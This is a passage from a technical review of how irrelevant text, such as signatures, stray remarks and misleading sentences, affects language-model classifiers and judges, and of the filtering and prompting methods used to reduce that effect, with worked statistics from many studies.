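| OffensEval (offensive language) | 33% | 89% / 43% | 77% / 55% | 84% / 48% |
| JigsawToxic (toxic comments) | 11% | 98% / 28% | 94% / 47% | 97% / 29% |

The models found most of the harmful sentences but also flagged many harmless ones. Llama flagged 37% of the JigsawToxic comments, although only 11% were toxic.

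To test dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser then gave the models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed, at between 10 and 100, and added harmless ones to make lists of up to 200 sentences. They repeated each combination 128 times with different random sentences.

As the lists grew, Llama's recall and precision both fell on all three collections, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Ghorbanpour and Fraser present these results as graphs, which clearly show the drop but not its exact size.

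The drop in recall is better evidence of distraction than the drop in precision. Precision would fall even if the model treated every sentence as before, because each added harmless sentence is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a model always finds 18 of 20 harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. In a list of 40 sentences, it wrongly flags 2 and its precision is 90%. In a list of 200, it wrongly flags 18 and its precision is 50%. Recall would not fall for this reason, so the harmless sentences must have made the harmful ones harder to find.

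In long lists, the models flagged about as many sentences as were actually harmful, even as more of the sentences they flagged were harmless. A forum that tracked only the share of harmful posts could therefore get an accurate figure and not notice that its moderators were receiving the wrong posts.

In lists of 1,500 tokens where a quarter of the text was harmful, Llama detected harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning and least reliably at the end. Laya did worst when the evidence was in the middle. All three models detected open insults more easily than implied ones.

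#### Monitoring a thread

Lower recall matters most when a thread contains only one harmful post. Suppose that recall falls from 90% to 60% in a long thread, and that the model finds or misses each harmful post independently. With five harmful posts, the chance of finding at least one is still

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

With only one, it is 0.60, so a single threat in a long, friendly conversation is easy to miss. The dilution experiment did not test anything this sparse, since its lists always had at least 10 harmful sentences. People can also add harmless text to make a harmful post harder to find.

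Checking each post separately avoids dilution but brings back the false alarms. Of every 1,000 comments in JigsawToxic, 108 are toxic. At the rates in the table, Llama would find about 106 of them but also flag about 268 harmless comments. Separate checks also need more requests and remove the conversation that gives some posts their meaning.

The lists were random mixtures of sentences, not conversations. Ghorbanpour and Fraser note that this might make the task easier than it would be with a real thread, because the model doesn't have to follow a discussion. But all three models are small and no longer current, and stronger models may miss fewer posts.

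### Medical exam questions with a stray remark

The best-known medical test of irrelevant text involves question answering, not classification. Vishwanath and colleagues built the benchmark, MedDistractQA, from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, they took a medical term from a wrong answer and had GPT-4o write a sentence that used the term but had no bearing on the patient's condition.

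In one version of the benchmark, the term has a non-medical meaning, as in "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer". In the other, the condition belongs to someone else, such as a relative or a pet. One question describes a man with slurred speech who smells of alcohol. In the added sentence, a friend of his aunt carries candy because she gets low blood sugar. GPT-4o chose low blood sugar as the cause of the man's symptoms and cited the candy as support.

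The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points.

| Type of model | Number of models | Term with a non-medical meaning | Someone else's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, general | 18 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Open, trained on medical text | 3 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Proprietary | 8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Individual models lost between 1.3 and 17.9 points. Models that did better on the original questions usually lost less, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, both since replaced by newer models, were among the steadiest. Extra training on medical text did not reliably help. Of two medical models built on Llama-3-8B, only one was significantly steadier than Llama-3-8B itself.

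Vishwanath and colleagues also tried to help the models by adding the medical textbook paragraph that a search tool ranked as the best match for each question. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9, depending on the model.

*Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) describes a similar test with neurosurgery exam questions. Every model lost accuracy when the questions contained uninformative medical language, and the proprietary models lost between 1.4% and 6.7%.

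These results probably overstate the harm that ordinary irrelevant text does in medical notes. Exam writers usually include a detail for a reason, so it could be sensible to use an odd remark as a clue. One GPT-4o answer referred to the added sentence as a "hint". Each added sentence in MedDistractQA also contains a term from a wrong answer, whereas most email signatures don't name a wrong label. The benchmark has no version with a neutral sentence, so its results don't show how much of the loss comes from the medical term and how much from adding any sentence.

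### Patient messages in a different style

Abinitha Gourabathina, a researcher at MIT, told MIT News that developers often test models on medical exam questions, but people use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is. That task is closer to classification. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested models on it with 61 questions from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit.

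They changed each message in nine ways that should not affect the medical advice. Some changes altered the tone, for example by adding words like "wow" and "really" (a "colourful" style) or "maybe" and "sort of" (an "uncertain" style). Others swapped or removed the patient's gender, or introduced typing errors, extra spaces or capital letters. None of these is a distractor in the strict sense, because none adds a separate irrelevant sentence, but the same invariance requirement applies.

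Four models replied to each message: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Llama-3-8B then read every reply and answered three yes-or-no questions about it:

- Does the reply tell the patient to manage the problem at home?
- Does it tell the patient to visit a clinic?
- Does it recommend a test, a referral or another medical resource?

Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the rate at which answers changed between identical runs. The table shows some of the remaining changes in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The last column covers cases where the model switched to advising home care although doctors had judged that the patient needed more.

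| Change to the message | Changed advice on home care | Changed advice on visiting a clinic | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful style | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain style | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The dangerous kind of error became more common on these questions, but overall accuracy did not change, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

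The figures for tone are less certain than those for extra spaces, because Llama-3-8B rewrote the messages in the colourful and uncertain styles and could have changed how serious a symptom sounds. A simple program inserted the spaces, so the medical content could not have changed. Llama-3-8B may also have misread some of the replies.

The study separately tested question answering by having the models name the disease in 1,333 cases, either from a written description or after a simulated conversation with the patient. Every type of change, including extra spaces, lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

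#### Comparison with human readers

People might also give different advice when a message changes style. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked four models and 36 medical students the three questions, using 800 versions of patient descriptions. No student saw two versions of the same case. The researchers concluded that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students, while model-written summaries and simulated conversations affected the students more than the models.

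The comparison for gender and style is weaker than it appears because it relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the answer to the original message helps predict the answer to the altered one. A model that always answers "no" never changes its answer, yet its mutual information is zero because there is no variation to predict. The models in this study almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so their scores on these two questions would have been low even if their answers had been stable. A flip rate, which measures how often answers change, would have avoided this problem.

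### Unrelated paragraphs in graded answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge that reads two answers to a question and decides which is better. This is classification with two labels, and an answer, like a review, can contain irrelevant text. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) named the problem *distraction bias* and included it in CALM, a set of tests for such judges. The distractor in CALM is a short paragraph about one of the two assistants that wrote the answers. According to the paragraph, the assistant loves pasta with homemade tomato sauce and likes to try desserts from other countries.

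In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) attached this paragraph to the answer the judge had rejected, asked the judge again, and then measured how often it agreed with human preferences.

| Type of question | Qwen2.5-7B, without → with the paragraph | Mistral-7B, without → with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 67.6% → 63.5% | 58.4% → 54.8% |
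| Maths | 66.5% → 58.2% | 50.3% → 53.2% |
| Factual | 68.6% → 66.1% | 53.0% → 55.2% |

With the pasta paragraph added, Qwen agreed with people less often on all three types of question, but Mistral's agreement rose on two of them. Agreement can rise when the paragraph makes a judge accept an answer it had wrongly rejected. Mistral was also close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

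Even the 8-point drop for Qwen on maths is only rough evidence. The judges sorted the questions into types themselves. Qwen classified 1,957 comparisons as maths without the paragraph and 2,138 with it, so the two percentages cover partly different questions.

#### Newer judges

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff ran a larger and more careful version of the test on eight typed decision models. Like Laya, these models return a probability for each permitted answer without generating text. Most are generative models that their developers retrained for this purpose. Across 439 questions, the researchers put the pasta paragraph after both answers and named each assistant in it in turn.

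Lukassen and colleagues also sent the original prompts twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed by chance. They counted a model as biased only if they could be confident that the added text changed more than 5% of verdicts beyond chance. By this rule, the pasta paragraph biased none of the eight models.

Smaller effects could still exist. Another irrelevant note, describing one of the assistants as a software engineer, changed about 4 more verdicts per 100 than chance alone would for the typical model. Lukassen and colleagues also cite an earlier study of Jev, one of the eight models, in which two unrelated sentences around the question changed 4.6% of decisions. An effect that size would not count as a bias under their rule, but it would change 46,000 decisions in a million.

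An answer's emotional tone affected accuracy far more than a stray note did. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered the typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not be the only cause.

Confidence was more useful here than it was for Laya. Across most of the tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. A company could therefore have a person check the uncertain verdicts, but that would not protect it against changes of tone, which flipped confident verdicts too.

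### Errors in a million messages

A few percent of wrong labels can matter even when the totals look right. Suppose a company receives a million messages, and 10% are complaints. Signatures, legal notices and quoted replies cause its classifier to miss 8% of the complaints and to flag 2% of the other messages as complaints.

| | Messages | Labelled "complaint" | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 100,000 | 92,000 | 8,000 |
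| Other messages | 900,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 110,000 | 26,000 |

The measured share of complaints is 11%, one percentage point too high, but 26,000 messages have the wrong label. About 8,000 customers with a complaint may get no answer, and 16% of the messages in the complaints queue are not complaints.

For a true share *p*, a miss rate *m* and a false alarm rate *f*, the measured share is

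measured share = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

With the same error rates, a true share of 20% gives a measured share of exactly 20%, even though 32,000 labels are wrong, because the 16,000 missed complaints and 16,000 false alarms cancel out. Relative to the true share, the distortion is greatest for rare labels. If only 2% of messages were complaints, the measured share would be 3.8%, almost double the true one, because nearly all messages would be non-complaints that the model could mislabel as complaints.

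If the company knows both error rates, it can work backwards to the true share:

*p* = (measured share − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*) = (0.11 − 0.02) / 0.90 = 0.10

People would have to label a random sample of the messages to estimate the rates. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify the 26,000 mislabeled messages.

### False differences between groups

Labeling errors make real differences look smaller when the error rates are the same everywhere. If complaints rise from 10% to 20% of messages, the measured share rises from 11% to 20%, so a 10-point increase looks like 9 points.

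When a classifier's error rate differs between sources, it can make the sources look different even if they are the same. Suppose the company also receives a million messages through a web form, which adds no signatures or legal notices, and the classifier labels all of them correctly. The true share of complaints is 10% for both email and the form, but the company measures 11% for email and 10% for the form. A manager might conclude that customers who write emails are less satisfied.

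A significance test would not catch this mistake. With a million messages from each source, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.1 points, so a gap of 1 point would look convincing. The same mistake can affect comparisons over time. If a large customer adds a longer legal notice to its emails in June, complaints may seem to rise that month.

The groups can also be groups of people. Gourabathina and colleagues chose typing errors and extra spaces partly to imitate patients who know little English or rarely use computers. If a model makes more mistakes on such messages, statistics based on its labels will be less accurate about these patients' needs than about other patients' needs.

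The changes also affected the models' advice differently for women and men. After the program inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Advice about visiting a clinic shifted more often for women with most of the changes. Advice about home care often shifted more for men, but the models wrongly told women to stay at home more often. A hospital that compared the advice given to women and men could mistake these errors for a difference in medical need.

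Added text does not always affect groups differently. Lukassen and colleagues added notes saying that one of the assistants was, for example, female, Black or a refugee. These notes changed no more verdicts than the neutral note about the software engineer, and the results for the six groups did not differ. Without the neutral note for comparison, the changes might have looked like prejudice. The result does not show that these models treat people fairly, because a one-sentence label on an AI assistant is very different from the names, dialects and topics that reveal identity in real messages.

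A company that wants to compare groups therefore needs a separate hand-labelled sample from each one. If it corrected the web form's figure with the error rates for email, it would turn an accurate 10% into 8.9%.

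## Removing irrelevant text before classification

The notice about Meeting Room 4 can't change a label if the classifier never receives it. *Context filtering* removes irrelevant text before classification. Masking attention heads has a similar aim, but someone first has to specify which text to block. A filter has to find that text itself, in four steps:

1. Split the document into parts, usually sentences or paragraphs.
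2. Judge each part against the question that the classifier has to answer.
3. Keep the relevant parts and drop the rest.
4. Classify what remains.

In the email about the leaking kettle, a good filter keeps the customer's one sentence and drops the signature and the legal notice. If the filter keeps the notice, the classifier usually does no worse than it would without a filter, but if the filter drops the customer's sentence, the classifier has no evidence for choosing a label. Most filters score each part of the text and keep the parts above a threshold, so a stricter threshold removes more irrelevant text but also more evidence.

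Step 2 needs the classification question because the question determines which text is relevant. A shop that labels both the topic and the urgency of its emails therefore has to filter each email twice. A filter that ignores the question can run once for all labels, but it can safely remove only text that is irrelevant to every label.

### Stripping known boilerplate

The simplest filter deletes exact copies of known text, such as the shop's own greeting and legal notice. The shop can find more boilerplate by counting repeated paragraphs, because a paragraph that appears word for word in emails from hundreds of customers is unlikely to show what any one of them wants.

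Exact matching fails as soon as the wording changes. Akbiyik, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs*, describe a system called SORE that compares meanings instead. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. SORE cleans web pages as follows:

1. It splits the page into segments and computes an embedding for each one, and another for the page's title and description.
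2. It treats the segments closest to the title and description as the core of the page. In one setting, these are the closest 10%.
3. It flags any other segment that is very close to a known type of unwanted text, such as advertisements or disclaimers, or very far from the core.
4. It deletes the flagged segments and records the reason for each deletion.

Akbiyik and colleagues compared SORE with a popular rule-based tool, ReadabilityJS, and with a generative model on about 200 web pages whose main text people had extracted by hand. Precision here is the share of the kept text that belongs to the main text, and recall is the share of the main text that a filter keeps.

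| Filter | Precision | Recall | Cost per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReadabilityJS | 57% | 94% | $7 |
| SORE | 70% | 84% | $3,600 |
| Generative model | 90% | 71% | $15,000 |

The generative model produced the cleanest text but lost 29% of the main content, while the rules lost only 6%. The rules, which need the least computation, might therefore be the safest filter for classification. Akbiyik and colleagues did not test this. They measured the quality of the extracted text, not the labels a classifier gave it.

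Another weakness of SORE is that it keeps text close to the subject of the page, even when that text is irrelevant to the label. For example, it would probably keep "The kettle is white and holds 1.5 litres" in a review of a kettle. Emails are harder to filter than web pages because their subject lines are often uninformative.

To avoid deleting too much, the company that runs SORE switches to more cautious cleaning when SORE removes an unexpectedly large part of a page. The smaller tool in *Cleaning English Abstracts of Scientific Publications* (2025) returns the original abstract if cleaning leaves nothing.

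### Selecting sentences

A filter can pick sentences to keep instead of text to delete. Khan and T tried a simple version of this with Laya. Their program scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question and the option names, giving rare words more weight. It keeps as many of the top-scoring sentences as fit in the input, in their original order.

Scoring sentences by the words they share with the question is a crude way to judge relevance. Suppose the question is "Is this review positive, negative or neutral?" The sentence "The kettle leaked on the first day" helps answer it but scores zero because the two share no words. An irrelevant sentence, "Report any positive test result to reception", scores much higher because it contains the rare word "positive".

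A selector can be trained to identify the sentences that matter for classification. *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification* (2025) describes one for scientific papers about the impact of invasive species. Its developers measured each sentence's importance by classifying the full paper with and without it. This reverses the distractor test, which adds a sentence instead of removing one. They then sorted each paper's sentences by importance into the top 20%, the middle 30% and the bottom 50%, and trained an encoder to predict these groups. A second encoder classified each paper from the 15 sentences that the selector ranked highest.

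This kind of score should count only changes towards the correct label, because otherwise a distractor that flips the label would look like an important sentence.

Any method of selecting sentences needs to be compared with random selection, because shortening the input may help regardless of which sentences are kept. *Improving the Efficiency of Long Document Classification using Sentence Ranking Approach* (2025) ranks sentences in Marathi articles by how distinctive their words are, and compares this method with choosing sentences at random and with using the first and last sentences of each article.

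### Classifying a document in pieces

A classifier can also read each part of a document separately. Laya's software offers a *window scan*, which divides the text into windows of 312 tokens, each starting 156 tokens after the previous one. Laya labels every window, and the software returns the label with the highest probability in any of them. For yes-or-no questions, it uses the highest probability of "yes". The scan relies on the window with the evidence producing the most confident answer, rather than measuring relevance directly.

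The scan runs the model once per window, so a document of 1,000 tokens takes 6 runs instead of one, and a document of 1,800 tokens takes 11. Khan and T compared the scan with other ways of fitting long documents into Laya's usual limit of 512 tokens. For the comparison, they made 1,120 documents by placing each of 80 short texts at seven positions in office boilerplate of two lengths.

| What the model receives | Released model | Short-row version |
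|---|---|---|
| Start of the document (default) | 28% | 33% |
| End of the document | 32% | 33% |
| Half from the start, half from the end | 34% | 39% |
| Sentences that share words with the question | 32% | 41% |
| Whole document, with a 2,048-token limit | 33% | 39% |
| Window scan | 40% | 46% |

These gains mix two effects, because none of the documents fits into 512 tokens and the default therefore loses evidence to truncation as well as to distraction. In the row with the higher limit, the model receives the whole document, which helps to separate the two. Selecting sentences raised the released model's accuracy by 4 points over the default, but the result was no better than with the whole document, so the gain may come entirely from recovering text that the default cut off. The window scan beat the whole document by 8 points, which truncation can't explain.

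Khan and T attribute the scan's gain to its shorter windows, where irrelevant text lowers Laya's accuracy less, rather than to finding the evidence. The results fit this explanation. The released model scored 79% on the short texts alone, so a method that reliably found the right window should get much closer to that figure than 40%. Only one or two of the 11 windows in a long document contain all the evidence. The others are mostly pure boilerplate, and any of them can determine the label if Laya's confidence is higher for that window. In the earlier experiments, Laya's confidence was no lower when the evidence was missing.

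The scan took about twice as long as one pass over an 1,800-token document. Khan and T did not test the scan on the version of Laya they trained on long documents, and that version may benefit less from it.

Generative models can also classify a text piece by piece. *Text Chunking for Document Classification for Urban System Management* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini on assigning categories to articles. The models found more of the categories that human raters had assigned when the articles were split into fixed-size pieces, without a large loss of precision. Splitting suits this task because an article can have several categories, and a single passage may be enough to justify one. For a single label such as overall sentiment, the program also needs a rule for combining the results when pieces receive different labels.

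### Models that select their own evidence

Before generative models became common, researchers built classifiers called *rationale models*, which filter a text before labeling it. The first part of the model selects words or sentences, called the rationale, and the second part predicts the label from the rationale alone. Developers usually train both parts together, using only the correct labels, so the first part learns to select whatever helps the second part predict correctly. Researchers originally designed these models to show people what a label was based on.

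Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested whether this design also protects against added text. They compared two rationale models, VIB and SPECTRA, with an ordinary classifier that reads the full text. All three used BERT encoders. They added one sentence to the start or end of each text: random words, a sentence from Wikipedia or a sentence written to mislead.

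Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered even the ordinary classifier's scores by only about 1 to 2 points, so filtering them out could recover little. The effect was much smaller than in Laya, perhaps because Chen and colleagues added one sentence to a longer text, while Khan and T surrounded a very short text with at least 100 tokens.

The misleading sentences reduced accuracy far more. For example, the sentence added to a positive beer review was "The tea looks horrible." Like the printer message, it expresses an opinion about something other than the product. The table shows accuracy with and without such sentences, averaged over the two positions.

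| Task | Full-text classifier | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of a beer | 93.8% → 59.5% | 93.8% → 88.0% | 95.4% → 89.7% |
| Cleanliness of a hotel | 99.5% → 79.3% | 94.0% → 59.3% | 94.5% → 51.3% |
| Checking a claim against a passage | 90.7% → 77.9% | 87.8% → 82.6% | 84.0% → 76.5% |
| Judging an answer about a passage | 70.7% → 63.0% | 65.4% → 63.6% | 63.8% → 63.3% |

The filter worked very well on beer reviews but made classification worse on hotel reviews, where SPECTRA did barely better than guessing between the two labels. Chen and colleagues traced the difference to the words in the added sentence. When they added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" to hotel reviews, VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" and "new". In beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from the added sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. The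 selector seems to have learned to pick words that usually decide the label, regardless of what they describe.

A smaller drop also doesn't always mean a better result. In the claim-checking task, SPECTRA lost 8 points and the full-text classifier lost 13, but SPECTRA ended up slightly less accurate because it had started lower. Selecting a rationale can lower accuracy on ordinary documents, and the protection against irrelevant text has to outweigh that loss.

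The position of the misleading sentence also mattered. In a test where the model had to find an answer in a passage, VIB's score fell from 77 to 41 out of 100 when the misleading sentence came first, but only to 72 when it came last.

Training the selector on evidence people had marked did not help. In the claim-checking task, VIB's loss grew from 5 to 9 points with this extra training. The selector picked more of the true evidence, but in several tasks it also picked the misleading sentence more often. Training the selector on examples of what to leave out worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted random Wikipedia sentences during training and penalised the selector for choosing them. This raised VIB's accuracy with misleading sentences from 82.6% to 87.0%, even though the Wikipedia sentences looked nothing like the misleading ones.

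### Filtering with a generative model

A generative model can filter a text by rewriting it. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, used two requests to the same model. The first contains the original text and asks for the part that is useful for answering the question, along with the question itself. The second contains only this rewritten version and asks for the answer. If *x* is the original text, then

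*x*′ = model(instruction to extract the relevant part, *x*)

answer = model(*x*′)

In one test, Llama-2-70B-chat rewrote arithmetic problems from Shi and colleagues to remove irrelevant sentences before answering them. One problem asks how many sweets Mary has and includes the sentence "Max has 1000 more books than Mary." The model used the 1,000 in its calculation when it answered directly, but it answered correctly after its rewrite left the sentence out. Rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% when the added sentences were on the topic of the problem, and by about 12 points when they were on other topics. In both cases, accuracy remained below the level for the problems without added sentences.

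The gain was larger on factual questions where the user had added a guess about the answer. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model achieved without the guess. A guess hints at the answer, so it is not strictly a distractor. The guesses were also easy to recognise because they began with words such as "I think the answer is".

To guard against lost evidence, a program could give the model both the original and the rewritten text. Weston and Sukhbaatar tried this on the factual questions, and accuracy was 74.5%, about 6 points lower than with the rewritten text alone. The guess in the original text still influenced the model, even though the rewritten text omitted it. A filter therefore works best when the model sees only the filtered text, but then the model can't recover evidence that the filter removed by mistake.

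A model that rewrites the text, instead of only deleting sentences, may shorten or rephrase the evidence. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off long passages when copying them. In one example from their paper, the user asked which American actor performs with the band Dogstar, and the model rewrote the question as "Who performs with the band Dogstar?" Changing "rather disappointing" to "not ideal" could affect a sentiment label. Rewriting is also slow, because the model has to generate every word it keeps. A program can avoid both problems by numbering the sentences and asking the model only for the numbers of those to keep.

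#### Spotting irrelevant text and ignoring it

*Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to study why a separate filtering step might help a model that can already recognise irrelevant text. The researchers took 500 school arithmetic problems and added sentences that were closely connected to the story but useless for the solution. In a problem about a man who sells shirts, for example, they added his opinion about the best number to sell per day.

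When asked whether a problem contained irrelevant information, the model identified the added sentence up to 75% of the time. With step-by-step reasoning, it wrongly answered 538 problems that it had solved correctly without the added sentence. In 378 of these (70%), it had correctly identified the sentence as irrelevant when asked.

This gap may exist because the model received separate requests to spot irrelevant information and to solve the problem. The second request did not mention irrelevant information, so the model may never have judged what was irrelevant while solving the problem.

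Jiang and colleagues therefore put the judgement first. Their method, Analysis to Filtration Prompting, works like this:

1. The model splits the problem into clauses and judges each one, giving a reason. Worked examples in the prompt show how.
2. It lists the information that it considers irrelevant.
3. A second prompt asks it to remove that information and return the rest of the problem.
4. The model solves the shortened problem.

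Asking the model for reasons raised the share of added sentences it identified to about 79%. It found nothing irrelevant in another 19% of problems and flagged something else in only 2%. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 50.2% to 74.9%, compared with 79.3% on the original problems. A variant of the same model that accepts longer inputs improved less, from 55.2% to 64.8%.

Every problem in this test contained exactly one irrelevant sentence. Real documents may contain none or many, and a model set up to find irrelevant text might remove something useful from a clean document.

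#### Small models trained to filter

Filtering a million emails with a generative model takes a lot of compute, but the model can produce training data for a smaller filter. Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (*Provence*, 2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer questions from retrieved passages and cite the sentences it used. They then trained a small encoder, DeBERTa, to predict which sentences the larger model would cite.

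Provence processes the question and the whole passage together and gives every token a probability of being useful. It then keeps each sentence in which more than half of the tokens have a probability above a threshold, so it can keep anywhere from none to all of the sentences. Many older filters keep a fixed number of sentences, so they include distractors when the evidence is short and drop evidence when it is long.

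On seven sets of questions about subjects from medicine to course timetables, Provence removed roughly 50–80% of the passage text. Llama-2-7B-chat answered about as well from the shortened passages as from the full ones, and slightly better on one set. For most of these questions the main benefit was speed, and the irrelevant sentences seem to have done little harm.

Chirkova and colleagues also placed one or two relevant sentences at different positions in unrelated Wikipedia passages. Provence usually kept only the relevant sentences, but it often missed them at the very beginning or end of a passage, because its training data had few relevant sentences in those positions. This would be a serious weakness for customer emails, where the request often comes in the first line. Provence was also built only for question answering in English. A later version, *XProvence* (2026), covers more languages,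 but there seem to be no published tests of either version as a filter before document classification.

### When filtering pays

Filtering helps only if it prevents more errors than it causes. Let *C* be the classifier's accuracy on clean documents, *D* its accuracy when they contain distractors, and *G* the accuracy of guessing. Suppose that a filter removes every distractor, that the evidence survives with probability *r*, and that the classifier has to guess when the evidence is gone. Accuracy with the filter is then

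*rC* + (1 − *r*)*G*

This is higher than *D* when

*r* > (*D* − *G*) / (*C* − *G*)

The table applies the formula to the released version of Laya with 800 added tokens, and to an invented classifier that loses little accuracy to distractors.

| Classifier and added text | Clean | With distractors | Guessing | Evidence must survive in more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, texts from other tasks | 79% | 42% | 27% | 29% of documents |
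| Laya, office boilerplate | 79% | 52% | 27% | 48% of documents |
| Strong classifier, three labels | 95% | 93% | 33% | 97% of documents |

For Laya, a filter that loses the evidence in half of all documents would still help slightly with boilerplate. For the strong classifier, a filter that loses it in one document out of 20 would do harm. The generative model that cleaned web pages kept only 71% of the main text. If evidence survived at the same rate, that filter would help Laya and hurt the strong classifier. (The two rates can differ, because a filter may be better at keeping the decisive sentence than the rest of the text.)

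The formula also assumes that every document contains distractors. If only a share *p* does, accuracy without a filter is *pD* + (1 − *p*)*C*, and the filter can damage clean documents too. The condition becomes

*r* > (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*C* − *G*) / (*C* − *G*)

If only one document in ten contains boilerplate, Laya's threshold rises from 48% to 95%. A company should therefore filter only documents that are likely to contain boilerplate, such as emails above a certain length.

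Real filters also miss some distractors. The results of Jiang and colleagues allow a rough check of how much this matters. Their method identified the added sentence in 78.9% of problems, where accuracy should return to 79.3%. It found nothing in 18.9%, where accuracy should stay at 50.2%. In the remaining 2.2% it flagged other information, and the answer is probably wrong. This gives

0.789 × 79.3% + 0.189 × 50.2% ≈ 72%

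The measured accuracy was 74.9%, higher than the calculated 72%, probably because the sentences that the model failed to identify were often harmless, and it solved about half of the problems containing them. For the variant that accepts longer inputs, the calculation also gives 72%, but the measured accuracy was only 64.8%. That variant may have identified fewer sentences, or damaged some problems when it rewrote them.

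A filter can help recent frontier models even less. In the question-answering tests by Zhang and colleagues, invented words did not lower GPT-5.5's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro. When *D* is at least as high as *C*, no filter can raise average accuracy. A filter could still prevent some individual flips that don't show up in the average, but it also causes flips if it sometimes drops evidence. Those tests did not involve document labels, so a company would have to measure *C* and *D* on its own documents before building a filter.

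### What filters miss

A filter that judges sentences one at a time can remove text that is relevant only in combination. Suppose a customer writes, "The kettle is a present. My mother's birthday is on Saturday. It still hasn't arrived." Together these sentences make the message urgent, but the filter could drop the first two. The tone of a long review can also depend on many mild remarks, none of which would pass a strict relevance threshold.

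*ChunkRank* (2026) measured a loss of this kind with Claude Haiku 4.5. On two sets of questions that mostly need only one passage, the model did about equally well with whole documents and with 256-token pieces. On questions that require facts from several places, it answered 55.1% correctly from whole documents and 34.6% from pieces. The program used the first answer that any piece produced, so a better way of combining answers might have recovered part of the difference, but a model still can't connect facts that it never receives in the same input.

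Other sentences matter because they reverse the meaning of their neighbours. If a review reads "The box promises the best kettle you will ever own. It lied.", a filter that removes "It lied." turns a complaint into praise. Removing single words can have the same effect. Many text-cleaning programs delete common words such as "the" and "is", and some also delete "not". *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing* (2025) therefore uses a prompt with an instruction to keep "not" when the task is sentiment analysis. Filters like Provence, which process all the sentences together, are more likely to keep such pairs than filters that score each sentence alone.

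Distractors that look like evidence are the hardest to remove, and they also did the most harm to Laya. A filter has to distinguish "The help desk fixed our printer. Brilliant work!" from praise for the kettle, a task nearly as hard as the classification itself. If the filter and the classifier learned from similar data, they may fail on the same text, as the rationale models did with hotel reviews.

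One response is to detect such documents without trying to repair them. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) trained a small encoder to recognise sets of retrieved documents that contain both true evidence and misleading text. For a question about the tallest building, the misleading text might name Taipei 101 or state that the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest. They trained the encoder only on examples with a wrong name, then also tested it on negated statements and other misleading text. When the encoder detects such a set, the system declines to answer. Otherwise a generative model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers or reports that the evidence is missing.

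The reported accuracy gains of up to 69 percentage points over single-model systems are based on a measure that counts a refusal as correct whenever misleading text is present. The gains therefore don't mean that the system answered more questions correctly. The equivalent for the shop would be to send suspicious emails to a person, which would avoid some wrong labels but require more manual work.

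## Prompts, extra reasoning and repeated sampling

A company that doesn't want to risk deleting evidence can change how it asks for the label instead of changing the document or the model. It can add an instruction to the prompt, mark where the review begins and ends, let the model reason before it answers, or ask several times and take the most common label. These methods are mainly for generative models, because an encoder such as Laya doesn't write out any reasoning and returns the same scores every time.

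### Asking the model to ignore irrelevant text

The cheapest change is one extra sentence:

> Is this review positive, negative or neutral? Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the review.

Shi and colleagues tried almost this wording in 2023 on their school arithmetic problems. In one, Maria wants to know what a year's supply of soap will cost, and the added sentence is about her neighbour's shampoo. They began with 100 problems that could be solved with at least one of their prompts, generated 58,052 versions with one irrelevant sentence each, and tested 4,000 of them. They mainly used code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model.

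They also tried a worked example that contains a distractor of its own. For the shop, it might be:

> Review: The toaster burns every slice. The car park closes at eight.
> Label: negative

Their third method was a majority vote over 20 sampled answers. The table shows accuracy for three ways of solving the problems. The last four columns are for problems with an irrelevant sentence.

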